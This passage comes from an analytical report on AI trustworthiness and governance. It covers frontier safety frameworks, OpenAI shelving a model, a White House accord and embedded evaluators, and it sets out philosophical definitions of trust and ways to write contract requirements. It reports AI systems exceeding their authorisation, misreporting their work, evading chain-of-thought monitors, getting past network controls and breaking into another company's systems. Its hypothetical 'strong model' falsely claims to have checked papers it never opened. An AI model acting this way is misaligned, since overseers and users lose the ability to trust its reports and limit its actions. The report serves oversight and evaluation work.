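3. The threshold determines the safeguards. A model with High capability needs them before release, and one with Critical capability also needs them during development. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes what followed the August finding: monitoring of every use of Astra with tools, and the company's strictest security for any work that involved it.
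4. People decide whether the safeguards are good enough. OpenAI has an internal Safety Advisory Group that may review these judgements and a board committee that oversees them, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

OpenAI acted at the second step before it had proof of the capability. A rule that applied only after such proof would give the company a reason to test less thoroughly.

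The framework defines capability and safeguards separately, but how much safeguarding it requires depends on capability. Suppose two models each try to break into an outside system once in every 1,000 runs. The weaker model succeeds in 1% of its attempts and the stronger in 50%. Over a million runs, each makes 1,000 attempts, so the weaker model breaks in 10 times and the stronger 500 times. The two have the same propensity to attempt break-ins, but the stronger model's developer has to block 98% of the attempts that would otherwise succeed to bring its total down to 10.

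A company can therefore stop complying with its own framework just by making a model more capable, even if the model's conduct and the safeguards around it stay the same. More important for the ministry, a model well below every threshold can overstep its instructions in 10 tasks out of 100 and still comply, because the framework covers severe harm and not routine work such as draft budgets. The ministry therefore can't infer from a supplier's statement of compliance whether the model will keep to the caseworker's files.

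Safeguards also use resources that could go into capability. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as running the models it monitors.

The more precisely a framework describes adequate safeguards, the more firmly it binds the company that wrote it. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical essay from 2025, criticizes the level of assurance the framework requires from safeguards and concludes that it "isn't much of a commitment". The essay also points out that OpenAI had not yet worked out its response to Critical capabilities. Sixteen months after publishing the framework, OpenAI was still developing some of those safeguards while training a model that needed them, and it wrote that it needed an approach beyond the framework. It promised a revision, but its releases in November 2026 still used the 2025 thresholds. OpenAI's Frontier Governance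 Framework, published in May 2026, explains how its practices fit Californian and EU law, but the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation and is the one to read for thresholds.

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, used to promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy that it would pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, in effect since 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge and instead relies on published roadmaps for safety work and reports on risk. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic argues that a pause by one developer does little for safety if less careful ones carry on.

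Under the old pledge, whether Anthropic had promised to stop depended only on the model's capability and the state of the safeguards. Now it also depends on how far Anthropic is ahead of its competitors, which is hard for a reader to judge when they keep their best models private. In 2025, OpenAI similarly reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risks had changed and would announce any adjustment publicly.

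### The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October and build into ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation". She said it also fell short in how it told users what work it had done. In internal tests, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor.

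Jain said the model was less prone to "model laziness", which includes giving up when a task becomes hard, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns*. This improvement may be connected to the safety concerns, because a more persistent model will meet more obstacles, and some of those are limits that someone set on purpose. Jain did not claim that one caused the other, but did say that "for anything regarding safety and alignment, there's a trade-off". Alignment here means making a model behave as its developers and users intend.

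Jain's explanation contained no capability threshold. OpenAI had already released GPT-6 Astra at the Critical level in cybersecurity, with added safeguards, so reaching that level did not in itself prevent a release. Like model A in the ministry's trial, GPT-6.1 Astra was better at finishing work and worse at staying within its permissions. OpenAI treated conduct as a separate requirement, and greater persistence did not make up for failing it.

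The decision is fairly strong evidence about OpenAI's priorities because the company gave up a planned product shortly before its developer conference. But OpenAI was also under heavy scrutiny after a series of incidents, including one in July in which its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A single decision made under those conditions doesn't show what the company would do under less scrutiny.

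OpenAI did not release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, partly because of poor reporting, but outsiders could not see what standard the model had failed to meet. In November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes the system card, the technical document that accompanied the release. On most alignment tests, the new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra, but it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. It may have been much better than GPT-6.1 Astra and still slightly worse than GPT-6 Astra, or OpenAI may have accepted a lower standard. Readers can't tell which without a published pass mark and the scores of all three models.

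On the day of the GPT-6.1 decision, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Ideally, this would be a safety case, a structured argument from evidence about risk, like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI called the full standard aspirational. If it published a safety case with each release, outsiders could at least compare its stated reasons for releasing one model and holding back another.

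### The White House accord

President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of control that companies training and deploying frontier models should set up:

- internal controls that monitor capabilities and alignment, including risks from cyberattacks and from biological and chemical threats
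- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent external auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes problems.

The accord treats capability and conduct as separate things to monitor. It sets one plain limit on conduct, which is that companies are to ensure their models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. It also has companies develop technology that "behaves as intended" and in a way that "builds trust". "Builds trust" concerns trust rather than trustworthiness, and "behaves as intended" leaves open whose intentions count, since a model could do exactly what its developer wanted and still mislead a customer.

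An outsider could check whether a company has appointed the team, the auditor and the committee, but would find it much harder to check whether they do their jobs. The accord names no common auditor and no single method of testing, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes, and none of the four layers includes a duty to publish what the auditor finds. Two companies could both comply even if one's audit was thorough and the other's superficial. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up part of the accord's terms as "police yourselves". Trump called the accord morally binding, but it is voluntary and adds no regulatory requirements.

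### Embedded evaluators

Outside researchers working inside a company could fill some of these gaps. In September 2026 Anthropic pledged to give independent evaluators the kind of access its employees have, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named the first four assessors on 16 November. OpenAI linked the project to the White House accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

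| Assessor | What it examines | Limits on the work |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Four months; OpenAI can ask for redaction of confidential information |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning | Narrower than the survey METR had proposed |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
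| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though Goodfire will also publish findings |

Apollo's terms show how such an arrangement can make a claim checkable. Its six researchers will test four statements, including that training did not reward subversion and that models have not attempted it during internal use. They will publish two reports with their methods and conclusions, and list the questions they could not assess. OpenAI may not ask for a redaction only because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish information from employees only if it can verify that information independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

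In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that their access is nothing like an employee's. He also noted that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices, which he considers the main job of such an evaluator. The assessors will therefore produce evidence mostly about the models' behaviour and the tools for monitoring it. They will produce much less evidence about whether OpenAI keeps its promises, which outsiders were already least able to check.

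HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, a copy of an NPR report, quotes a similar complaint from Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale. She said only two of the assessors seem able to talk to employees and none can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more staff, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement over time. Transluce and OpenAI plan a second, broader assessment in early 2027, so the first phase may not fairly represent the final one.

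### The claim that safety and capability advance together

Developers often argue that safety and capability support each other. OpenAI expects its models to do most security work soon, including defence against other models, and thinks its safeguards will then "scale with model capability". It already directs teams of its strongest models to try to escape from its research environment so staff can find weaknesses first. If this works, gains in capability will also bring some gains in safety.

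The same gain also strengthens the models that the safeguards have to contain. OpenAI has found that monitoring a model gets harder as its capabilities increase, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report that draws on TechCrunch. In some tests GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. Whether the company ends up safer depends on whether safeguards or capabilities improve faster, and OpenAI's conduct in 2026 suggests that the safeguards had fallen behind. It paused part of its training for two weeks in the summer to strengthen them. In September a model in training got past the network controls, and IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that the company then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days. OpenAI would have had less reason to stop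 if its safeguards had kept pace with capability. Its statement that its ability to secure models "must stay ahead" describes an obligation, without claiming that the company is meeting it.

Critics reply that a company will not keep such an obligation if competitors can gain from its caution. Anthropic's dropped pledge is their best evidence, because the company gave competition as a reason. OpenAI's embedded assessments are weaker evidence. They fall short of what Altman promised, but OpenAI may have narrowed them to protect confidential information rather than to keep up with competitors. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and the state's attorney general alleged that the company's culture puts growth and rapid development before safety, though this is only one side's account.

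Some evidence also counts against the critics. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra and stopped training although no law required it to. Anthropic no longer promises to pause, but it delayed the first stage of training for new frontier models by six weeks and said the decision was unrelated to any safety incident. Companies do sometimes hold back voluntarily, but their written promises are a poor guide to when they will.

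OpenAI has since accepted much of the critics' reasoning. It said its pause had hurt its competitive position, and complained that it had to make such choices without knowing whether other developers applied comparable standards. As InfoCom reported on 1 December 2026, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, now propose shared standards so that more careful companies are not at a disadvantage. Developers would have to show that they had sufficient safeguards before a model crossed a set capability level. The standards would also limit how far AI systems may exceed human abilities, and society could raise the limit as confidence in safety techniques grew.

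Altman and Brockman justify the limit by arguing that even a fully aligned system could escape human control if its abilities went far beyond what people can understand. On this view, perfect commitment in the model would not make the whole arrangement trustworthy, and beyond some point the only remedy would be less capability.

The proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits and what role governments would play. It would base the limits largely on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of a text, together with other evaluations. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and doesn't capture the gains models make by reasoning in steps. OpenAI has published figures for its own models, but they come from its internal code and outsiders cannot verify them.

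## Deciding whether trustworthiness can be defined without performance

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra over its conduct even though the model had become better at finishing its work. The decision assumes that a model can improve at its tasks and still deserve less trust. Philosophers and AI researchers disagree about how far that assumption holds. Some define good conduct in an AI system without mentioning how well it does its tasks, while others define trustworthiness in terms of accuracy and similar measures.

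A definition of trustworthiness leaves out performance if we can apply it to a model without knowing how many tasks the model gets right. To test the arguments, suppose the ministry gives 100 benefit claims to each of two models.

- The weak model accepts 30 claims and decides all of them correctly. It passes the other 70 to a caseworker and says that they are beyond it.
- The strong model accepts all 100 and decides 95 correctly. In ten of them it tells the caseworker that it has checked the claimant's papers when it has only guessed what they contain, although it could have opened them.

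An official might hesitate to use the weak model because it would send back most of the caseload, and the strong one because its reports can't be taken at face value. A good definition of trustworthiness should explain both reactions.

### Ability and aims

The most general argument for leaving performance out rests on the orthogonality thesis. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, claims that intelligence and final goals can vary independently, so that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to an end. A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake, and one of his examples is counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. The argument runs as follows:

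1. Whether a system deserves trust depends partly on its final goals.
2. Almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal.
3. So a system's intelligence does not settle whether it deserves trust.

One objection to the second premise is that a sufficiently intelligent agent would discover what is right and would then want to do it. Bostrom replies with David Hume's view that beliefs cannot move anyone to act without some desire. He adds that the thesis could hold even if Hume was wrong, because a strong enough desire could override whatever the agent believed it ought to do. He also borrows Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about all his future pain except pain on Tuesdays. Parfit thought this irrational, but the man could still be excellent at planning, which is roughly all Bostrom means by intelligence.

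The argument fits the strong model well, because the model can check the papers and report what it has done, but neither skill gives it the aim of telling the caseworker the truth. The argument fits the weak model less well. Bostrom allows that a very unintelligent system may be unable to have complex motivations, because these require memory and must connect with its decisions. Declining a claim because it is too hard requires some understanding of what the claim involves, so a model below a certain level couldn't do it whatever its goals were.

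The thesis is also about what is logically possible. Bostrom notes that it does not imply that giving an agent a chosen goal is easy in practice. It also does not imply that an agent's conduct is independent of its intelligence, because a more intelligent agent is more likely to see which steps would serve its goals. For example, an agent that misses out on good deals because nobody trusts it has a reason to make keeping its commitments one of its final goals, and to let others verify that it has this goal. Greater intelligence could improve the agent's conduct by helping it see this. But if nobody could verify the goal, the agent might do just as well by only seeming trustworthy.

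So the argument shows that intelligence is not enough for trustworthiness. It leaves open whether some ability is necessary.

### Trying to do what the operator wants

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, leaves ability out more directly. In an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021), he called a system "intent aligned" if it is trying to do what we want it to do. The argument from this definition has three steps:

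1. A system is aligned if it is trying to do what its operator wants.
2. A system can try and fail, and it can be able to succeed without trying.
3. So we can call a system aligned without knowing how well it performs.

Under this definition, a model that sends a letter to a claimant's old address because the file is out of date can still be aligned. Correcting the file would make the model more useful but no more aligned. The weak model easily meets the definition because it does what it can and hands over the rest, which is what the ministry wants.

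The strong model is harder to judge. If it made the false reports to get a higher score for speed, it was not trying to do what the ministry wanted. But if it wrongly believed that the ministry cared only about quick decisions and regarded the reports as a formality, it would count as aligned, even though it had told the caseworker something false ten times. To apply the definition, we need to know what a model is trying to do, and we may not be able to work that out from its output alone. There is also no sharp line between sincerely but badly misunderstanding what the operator wants and pursuing something else.

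An aligned system is not necessarily trustworthy. It may try to do what its operator wants but lack the ability, or its operator may want something bad. If a lender's model hides fees from borrowers on the lender's instructions, it is aligned with the lender, but the borrowers have no reason to trust it. Intent alignment therefore covers only part of the commitment that trustworthiness requires, and does not cover competence.

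### Honesty and truthfulness

The separation is most exact for what a system says. Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, define three properties:

- A system is honest if it states only what it believes.
- It is undeluded if it believes only what is true.
- It is truthful if it states only what is true.

An AI system is honest if it states only what it believes, and undeluded if it believes only what is true. A system that is both is truthful, meaning that it states only what is true. Honesty is a matter of commitment, while being undeluded is mostly a matter of competence. The argument for separation is therefore that if honesty is what remains of truthfulness when we take away knowledge of the world, we can define at least one part of trustworthiness without reference to performance.

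In practice, all three properties come in degrees, and honesty and truthfulness can rank models differently. Suppose the ministry asks both models 100 factual questions. The weak model has beliefs about 50 of them and is right about 45. It states all 50 beliefs and declines the other questions, so 100% of its statements are honest and 90% are true. The strong model has a belief about every question and is right about 98, but it answers four of those 98 falsely, believing its answers to be false. Its statements are therefore 96% honest and 94% true, which makes it more truthful but less honest than the weak model. Whether real models become more honest as they become more capable has to be measured.

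A system that has no beliefs and states nothing satisfies all three definitions. Evans and colleagues therefore want developers to raise both the probability that what a system states is true and the probability that it will state a truth if someone asks for it. The ministry also needs a model that gives true answers when asked, so it wouldn't buy one for its honesty alone, even though it can define honesty without mentioning performance.

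Evans and colleagues nevertheless prefer to base public standards on truthfulness. To check honesty, an evaluator has to know what a system believes, and a developer who wanted a system capable of lying could build one whose beliefs nobody could identify. Training that rewarded a system both for making a false statement and for passing an honesty check might also lead it to believe the statement. If the strong model came to believe that guessing from the claim form counted as checking the papers, it would pass the honesty check and still mislead the caseworker.

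The proposed standard is to avoid "negligent falsehoods", meaning statements that are unacceptably likely to be false and that AI systems of the time could feasibly have recognised as such. This standard depends on performance because it rises as AI improves. An error that no model could have recognised in 2021 could count as negligent in 2026, so an old model could start to fail the standard without having changed. Honesty is easier to separate from performance than truthfulness is, but harder to check.

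### Trustworthiness as a set of capabilities

Ferrario (2025), in *A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, defends the opposite view, that trustworthiness is a "composite" capability. His reasoning comes down to this:

1. Organisations and societies set principles that AI should uphold, such as safety and transparency.
2. Designers translate the principles into capabilities of the system, including accuracy and fairness.
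3. A system is trustworthy to the extent that it maintains the capabilities its context requires.
4. So trustworthiness consists of capabilities.

He illustrates this with a toy system whose only requirement is accuracy above 90%. Its trustworthiness level is 1 if accuracy is at least 90%, 0.5 if it is between 70% and 90%, and 0 below that. The strong model scores 1 despite its ten false reports. The weak model scores 0 if the ministry counts declined claims as errors, because it decided only 30 out of 100 correctly. If the ministry counts only accepted claims, the weak model got 30 out of 30 right and scores 1. A real list of requirements could include accurate reporting, which would lower the strong model's score. The result therefore depends on which requirements someone lists and how they count declined claims.

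Ferrario's levels also change over time. Accuracy can fall when the world changes, and designers retrain the system to restore it. If the ministry introduced a new claim form and the strong model's accuracy fell from 95% to 85%, the model's level would drop from 1 to 0.5, even though it was as honest as before. The ministry would want to know about the drop, but it would need a different remedy from the one for false reports.

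The conclusion depends on a wide sense of "capability". One of Ferrario's sample requirements caps the false positive rate across demographic groups at 7.5%, and he counts staying within the cap as a capability. In the narrower sense of what a system is able to do, it could be capable of staying within the cap and still exceed it. The strong model is capable of reporting accurately in that narrower sense. Ferrario's levels track whether a system meets its requirements in operation, which takes both ability and conduct. His account makes performance part of trustworthiness, but it doesn't imply that a general gain in ability makes a system more trustworthy.

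### Competence and preference

A simpler argument for building performance in starts from everyday trust. Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, imagines a friend who promises to climb Mount Everest with him. The friend is enthusiastic and means to keep his word, but he isn't remotely fit enough, so it would be difficult to trust him to do it. The general argument is short:

1. To deserve trust with a task, one must be able to do it.
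2. How well someone can do a task is a matter of performance.
3. So no definition of trustworthiness for a task can leave out performance at that task.

This is the best argument against full separation. The weak model doesn't deserve trust with the 70 claims it declined. Someone who favours separation could answer that the model never took on those claims, so it didn't break a commitment, and Hawley's account is about keeping commitments. But this answer works only because the model correctly picked out the 30 claims it could handle. If it had accepted 40 and mishandled ten, its good intentions wouldn't have helped those ten claimants. Knowing one's limits is an ability, so even the most cautious model needs some competence, though it may not need much at casework.

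The strong model can decide nearly every claim, but the ministry still has a reason not to trust it. The argument therefore does little to show that a capable model is trustworthy.

A bolder argument turns every gain in ability into a gain in alignment:

1. A system is aligned to the extent that it satisfies people's preferences.
2. People prefer abler systems.
3. So a system becomes more aligned as it becomes abler.

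The first premise replaces Christiano's "trying" with succeeding. A system can try to do what someone wants and fail, and greater ability directly improves only its chance of success. The second premise is true if everything else is equal. The ministry would prefer a model that made 95 correct decisions to one that made 30 if both reported their work accurately. But it would also prefer a lower price, and a lower price doesn't make a model more aligned or trustworthy.

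The argument's main weakness is that a caseworker who believes the strong model's ten false reports may be perfectly satisfied because the deception worked. Defenders of the argument could count only the preferences of people who know the facts. But well-informed people usually want a system that doesn't deceive them as well as one that is capable, and these two preferences can conflict. It then no longer follows that a more capable system is always better aligned.

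### Whether only people and institutions can be trustworthy

Some philosophers think the dispute starts from a mistake, because an AI system is the wrong kind of thing to be trustworthy. Ryan compares three accounts of trust, all of which require confidence that the other party will do something, belief in their competence, and vulnerability to what they do. He accepts that AI can meet these conditions. The account he calls rational requires nothing more and treats trust as a prediction, which Ryan considers only reliance. The other two also require the possibility of betrayal and a suitable motive, either good will or a sense of what one owes the other person. He argues that AI can't meet these further conditions because it has no emotions and nobody can hold it responsible for what it does.

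In 2020, Ryan limited his argument to systems built for specific tasks because he regarded general AI as speculative. Frontier models now do far more kinds of work than the systems he had in mind. But doing more kinds of work doesn't by itself give a system emotions or responsibility, so his argument could still apply to today's models.

Bryson (2018), in *AI & Global Governance*, reaches a similar conclusion by treating trust as a relationship between peers. She wants companies to engineer AI for accountability instead, by keeping logs, documenting tests and accepting liability. She wrote that within a week of every death involving a driverless car, the world had learned what the car had perceived and why it had acted as it did. Both she and Ryan worry that companies will use talk of trustworthy AI to shift responsibility onto their products.

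The objection is reasonable, since a claimant whom the ministry wrongly turns down needs a person to appeal to, and the strong model can't pay compensation. But it doesn't show that the two goals are the same. Bryson writes that we can know how likely a system is "to perform the task assigned, and only that task". The words "only that task" add a limit on conduct to the requirement to perform, so a ministry that took her advice and dropped the word "trustworthy" would still have to check both. It would also see from good logs that the strong model had never opened the papers.

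Other philosophers reject the objection. *Trustworthy AI*, a 2024 reply to commentators, points out that people say they trust a well-maintained new car and distrust a neighbour's battered old one. A car cannot betray anyone, so if trust requires the possibility of betrayal, all these people are mistaken, and philosophers who say it does have to explain why. This is weak evidence, because everyday speech is often loose.

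*Beyond the algorithm* summarises a fuller alternative from Simion and Kelp, who define trustworthiness as a disposition to fulfil one's obligations. They hold that good will can strengthen trustworthiness but is not essential to it. An AI system's obligations come from its functions, including those its designers intended and those it has acquired through a history of successful use. On this account a machine can be trustworthy, but only in relation to its functions. The weak model falls short of its obligations if its designers meant it to decide every claim, but fulfils them if they meant it to deal with the easy claims and pass on the others. The strong model falls short if accurate reporting is part of its function.

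### Whether safety belongs to the model

*AI safety is not a model property* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) raises a different objection, which is that, with a few exceptions, nobody can say whether a model is safe without specifying where and how people will use it. Its example is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email to trick someone into opening a harmful link or attachment. The email may look like any other message about an urgent deadline. The harmful part is the page or file, which is never shown to the model. A model could be guaranteed never to help with phishing only if it refused to write any emails.

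Even a perfectly truthful model could contribute to deception. Narayanan and Kapoor describe someone who asks a model for accurate summaries of news stories and then adds misleading context. Each statement the model makes is true, but readers still end up with a false belief.

They direct the argument mainly at misuse, and say it applies less strongly to accidents and to reward hacking, in which a system gets a high score in a way its designers didn't intend. They also accept that some material is harmful whatever anyone does with it. The strong model's false reports were not misuse by an outsider, and the model wasn't missing any context, since it could have opened the papers and knew it hadn't. Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replies that some safety measures make sense in the model and others in the system or setting around it. The ministry could ask the developer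 to train the model to report accurately, and could also install software that records which files the model opens.

The objection still gives officials a good reason to specify where a model is trustworthy, and for what. Suppose another office bought the weak model and removed the option of passing claims to a caseworker. The model would have to answer all 100 claims and might get most of them wrong, even though the model itself had not changed.

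### Competence for a stated task

These arguments support the view that competence at a stated task is necessary for trustworthiness but not sufficient. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2020) provides the vocabulary for this view. It calls whatever a person trusts a model to do a "contract", and says that a model is trustworthy to a contract if it is capable of maintaining it. A contract can be about privacy or discrimination as well as accuracy. The paper insists on making the contract explicit, because users may otherwise assume one that the developer never meant the model to keep.

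One of their examples applies to the weak model. A model that sorts items into two classes and is right half the time does no better than a coin toss. If an explanation of how it works shows that it is more likely to be right about some kinds of item, users can trust it more on those items, although its overall accuracy hasn't changed. Similarly, the weak model decides only 30% of the claims, but the caseworker knows which ones because the model declines to decide the rest.

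The table applies three possible contracts to the two models.

| Contract | Weak model | Strong model |
|---|---|---|
| Decide at least 90 of the 100 claims correctly | Breaks it, with 30 | Keeps it, with 95 |
| Get at least 95% of accepted claims right | Keeps it, with 30 out of 30 | Keeps it, with 95 out of 100 |
| Report only the checks it has made | Keeps it | Breaks it in ten claims |

If the ministry needs all three, neither model is good enough. The ministry could still use the weak model for the simplest claims under the second and third contracts, and keep its caseworkers for the rest.

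The definition needs one change to classify the last row correctly. The strong model is capable of reporting accurately, so it is trustworthy to that contract by the wording of Jacovi and colleagues. They deliberately left out intent. They say that trust between people requires both the ability and the intent to keep to a contract, but that an AI system has no real intent and its capabilities are well defined. This is easier to accept for a credit-scoring model, one of their examples, than for a model that can choose whether to check a file or only claim to have checked it.

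*Trust in AI* (2022) also uses contracts, but scores a model on how likely it is to succeed on one, given the evidence about its behaviour. By that standard the strong model does badly on the third contract whatever it intended. The intermediate view then becomes:

1. A model deserves trust with a task only if it can do the task to the agreed standard.
2. It must also be likely to do the task within the agreed limits, including when nobody is checking.
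3. The strong model meets the first condition and not the second.
4. So competence is necessary for trustworthiness but not sufficient.

The second condition is harder to verify. Jacovi and colleagues accept an evaluation as grounds for trust only if its cases match those the model will handle in use. A model that reported accurately only when it detected a test could pass an evaluation its designers thought was realistic. Jacovi and colleagues consider data from actual use the most representative evidence, although nobody controls which cases it contains. The ministry could compare the model's reports with its file logs from ordinary working days.

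Jacovi and colleagues also propose a test of whether users' trust has a sound basis. The evaluator measures how much people trust a model, changes how trustworthy it is, and measures their trust again. If the strong model's false reports rose from 10 to 20 in every 100 claims and the caseworkers trusted its reports as much as before, their trust would have to rest on something else, such as a well-designed screen.

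### Models with no single task

Frontier models are hard to fit into this scheme because they have no single task. Jacovi and colleagues say that broad trust is built on many contracts, each of which may need its own evaluation method. *Trust in AI* adds that a model can be very trustworthy on one contract and not on others, and recommends considering the scores, risks and consequences together before deciding how closely people should supervise the model. It also recognises that a contract's tasks may be underspecified, and that evaluators may have no sample of them before deployment. This is normal for a general-purpose model, because users keep finding new tasks after its release.

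It is therefore unclear which contracts should count. Suppose a developer tests its model on 200 contracts and the model keeps 190 of them. The 95% success rate is of little use to a ministry whose work depends on three of the ten it broke. The developer also chose the 200 contracts and could have raised the rate by choosing easier ones. Weighting the contracts by importance would help, but a hospital and a software company would want different weights.

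It is also unclear what a general-purpose model commits to when it answers a request. If each answer commits it to being right, it has to recognize its limits in every subject its users might raise. If its developer promises only a model that tries to help, the model can fail constantly without breaking that promise. Many users would probably expect something in between, but they will have to guess what the commitment is unless the developer states it.

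Competence and commitment may also carry over differently from one task to another. Mayer and colleagues observed that a person's ability in one field doesn't guarantee ability in another. Some limits on conduct, such as "Report only the checks you have made", mean the same thing whether the task involves benefit claims, medical records or computer code. Developers could state such a limit once for all tasks, but they would have to set a standard of competence for each one. That makes commitment easier than competence to define for a general-purpose model, though a model that keeps to the limit on benefit claims could still break it when writing code.

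## Writing requirements that better performance alone cannot satisfy

Once the ministry knows which commitments it wants from a model, it has to write them into a contract in a form that a tester can check. Sample requirements can be too vague for this. In the hiring-platform example from Villamizar and colleagues, the robustness requirement mentions disturbed inputs but sets no threshold, so a supplier could claim to meet it with almost any result.

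Adding a threshold to a requirement is not enough, because the threshold may measure only performance. An official can check a draft requirement by imagining that the supplier replaces the model with one that completes more tasks but otherwise behaves the same. If the new model would pass where the old one failed, better performance alone can satisfy the requirement. For example, a model that made fewer mistakes would probably meet the requirement "Keep complaints from claimants below 20 a month", even though it sounds like a requirement about conduct.

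### Five forms of requirement

Five kinds of requirements do much better on this check. In the examples, a closed file is a file the caseworker has not opened.

- A fixed limit on conduct: "In 300 test tasks, the model must try to open a closed file in no more than three."
- A ratio to the system's own baseline: "When testers reword the instructions, the model must complete at least 95% as many tasks as it did with the original wording."
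- A measure conditional on failure: "Of the tasks that the model gets wrong, it must have marked at least 80% for a caseworker to check."
- A comparison at equal capability: "On the tasks that both versions complete, an update must try to open closed files no more often than the version it replaces."
- A duty of disclosure or audit: "The supplier must give the ministry the log of every test run, including the failed ones."

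Suppose model A improves from 80 completed tasks in 100 to 90, and nothing else about it changes. The supplier has sold the ministry a better model but is no closer to meeting any of these requirements. The model still oversteps in ten tasks. If rewording the instructions used to reduce its successes by a tenth, it now completes 81 reworded tasks, up from 72, but that is still 0.90 of the number it completes with the original wording. If it used to mark half of its 20 errors for checking, it now marks half of its ten.

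Conduct can also get worse while performance improves. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) cites experiments in which AI agents passed work down a chain of other agents. In some of these arrangements, agents in longer chains completed more of the work but exceeded their permissions more often.

### The Princeton study

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) quantifies most of these forms in agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools such as web browsers and databases. Fields such as aviation and nuclear power have long treated reliability as more than average success. The Princeton researchers took four dimensions of reliability from these fields and devised twelve metrics.

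| Dimension | What it covers | Metrics |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether the agent behaves the same way when it repeats a task | Outcomes, mix of actions, order of actions, use of resources |
| Robustness | Whether it copes with changed conditions | Tool faults, changed data formats, reworded instructions |
| Predictability | Whether its stated confidence matches its results | Calibration, telling successes from failures, a combined score |
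| Safety | How often it breaks set rules, and how badly | Compliance, harm severity |

The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on two benchmarks. They used the 165 general tasks in GAIA's validation set, which involve browsing the web, handling files and reasoning in several steps. They also used airline tasks from τ-bench, in which the agent serves simulated customers and can change bookings or issue refunds. They included only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because the other 24 contained errors. Each agent attempted every task five times. The researchers also reworded the instructions, made tools fail and changed the format of the data.

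Three of the metrics are especially useful for writing requirements. Outcome consistency measures whether an agent that repeats a task gets the same result each time. If p is the share of attempts at a task that succeed, then

outcome consistency = the average of (2p − 1)² over all tasks.

A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time.

Prompt robustness is a ratio to the agent's own baseline:

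prompt robustness = accuracy with reworded instructions ÷ accuracy with the original instructions, with a maximum of 1.

An agent that completes 80% of tasks as written and 72% after rewording scores 0.90. So does one that falls from 40% to 36%.

Harm severity is conditional on failure. For each task in which the agent breaks a rule, the researchers take the worst violation and give it a weight of 0.25 for low severity, 0.5 for medium or 1 for high. Then

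harm severity = 1 − the average weight over the tasks with a violation.

A higher score therefore means milder harm, despite the name. If an agent broke a rule in four tasks, three times mildly and once severely, the average weight would be about 0.44 and the score 0.56. Completing more tasks without a violation would not change the score.

The compliance metric is closest to a fixed limit on conduct, because it counts violations even in tasks that end well. In one of the paper's examples, an airline agent correctly changes a booking but skips the identity check because the caller gives a booking reference. The caller is the real account holder, so no one is harmed, but someone who guessed a reference could get past the agent the same way.

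### What the study found

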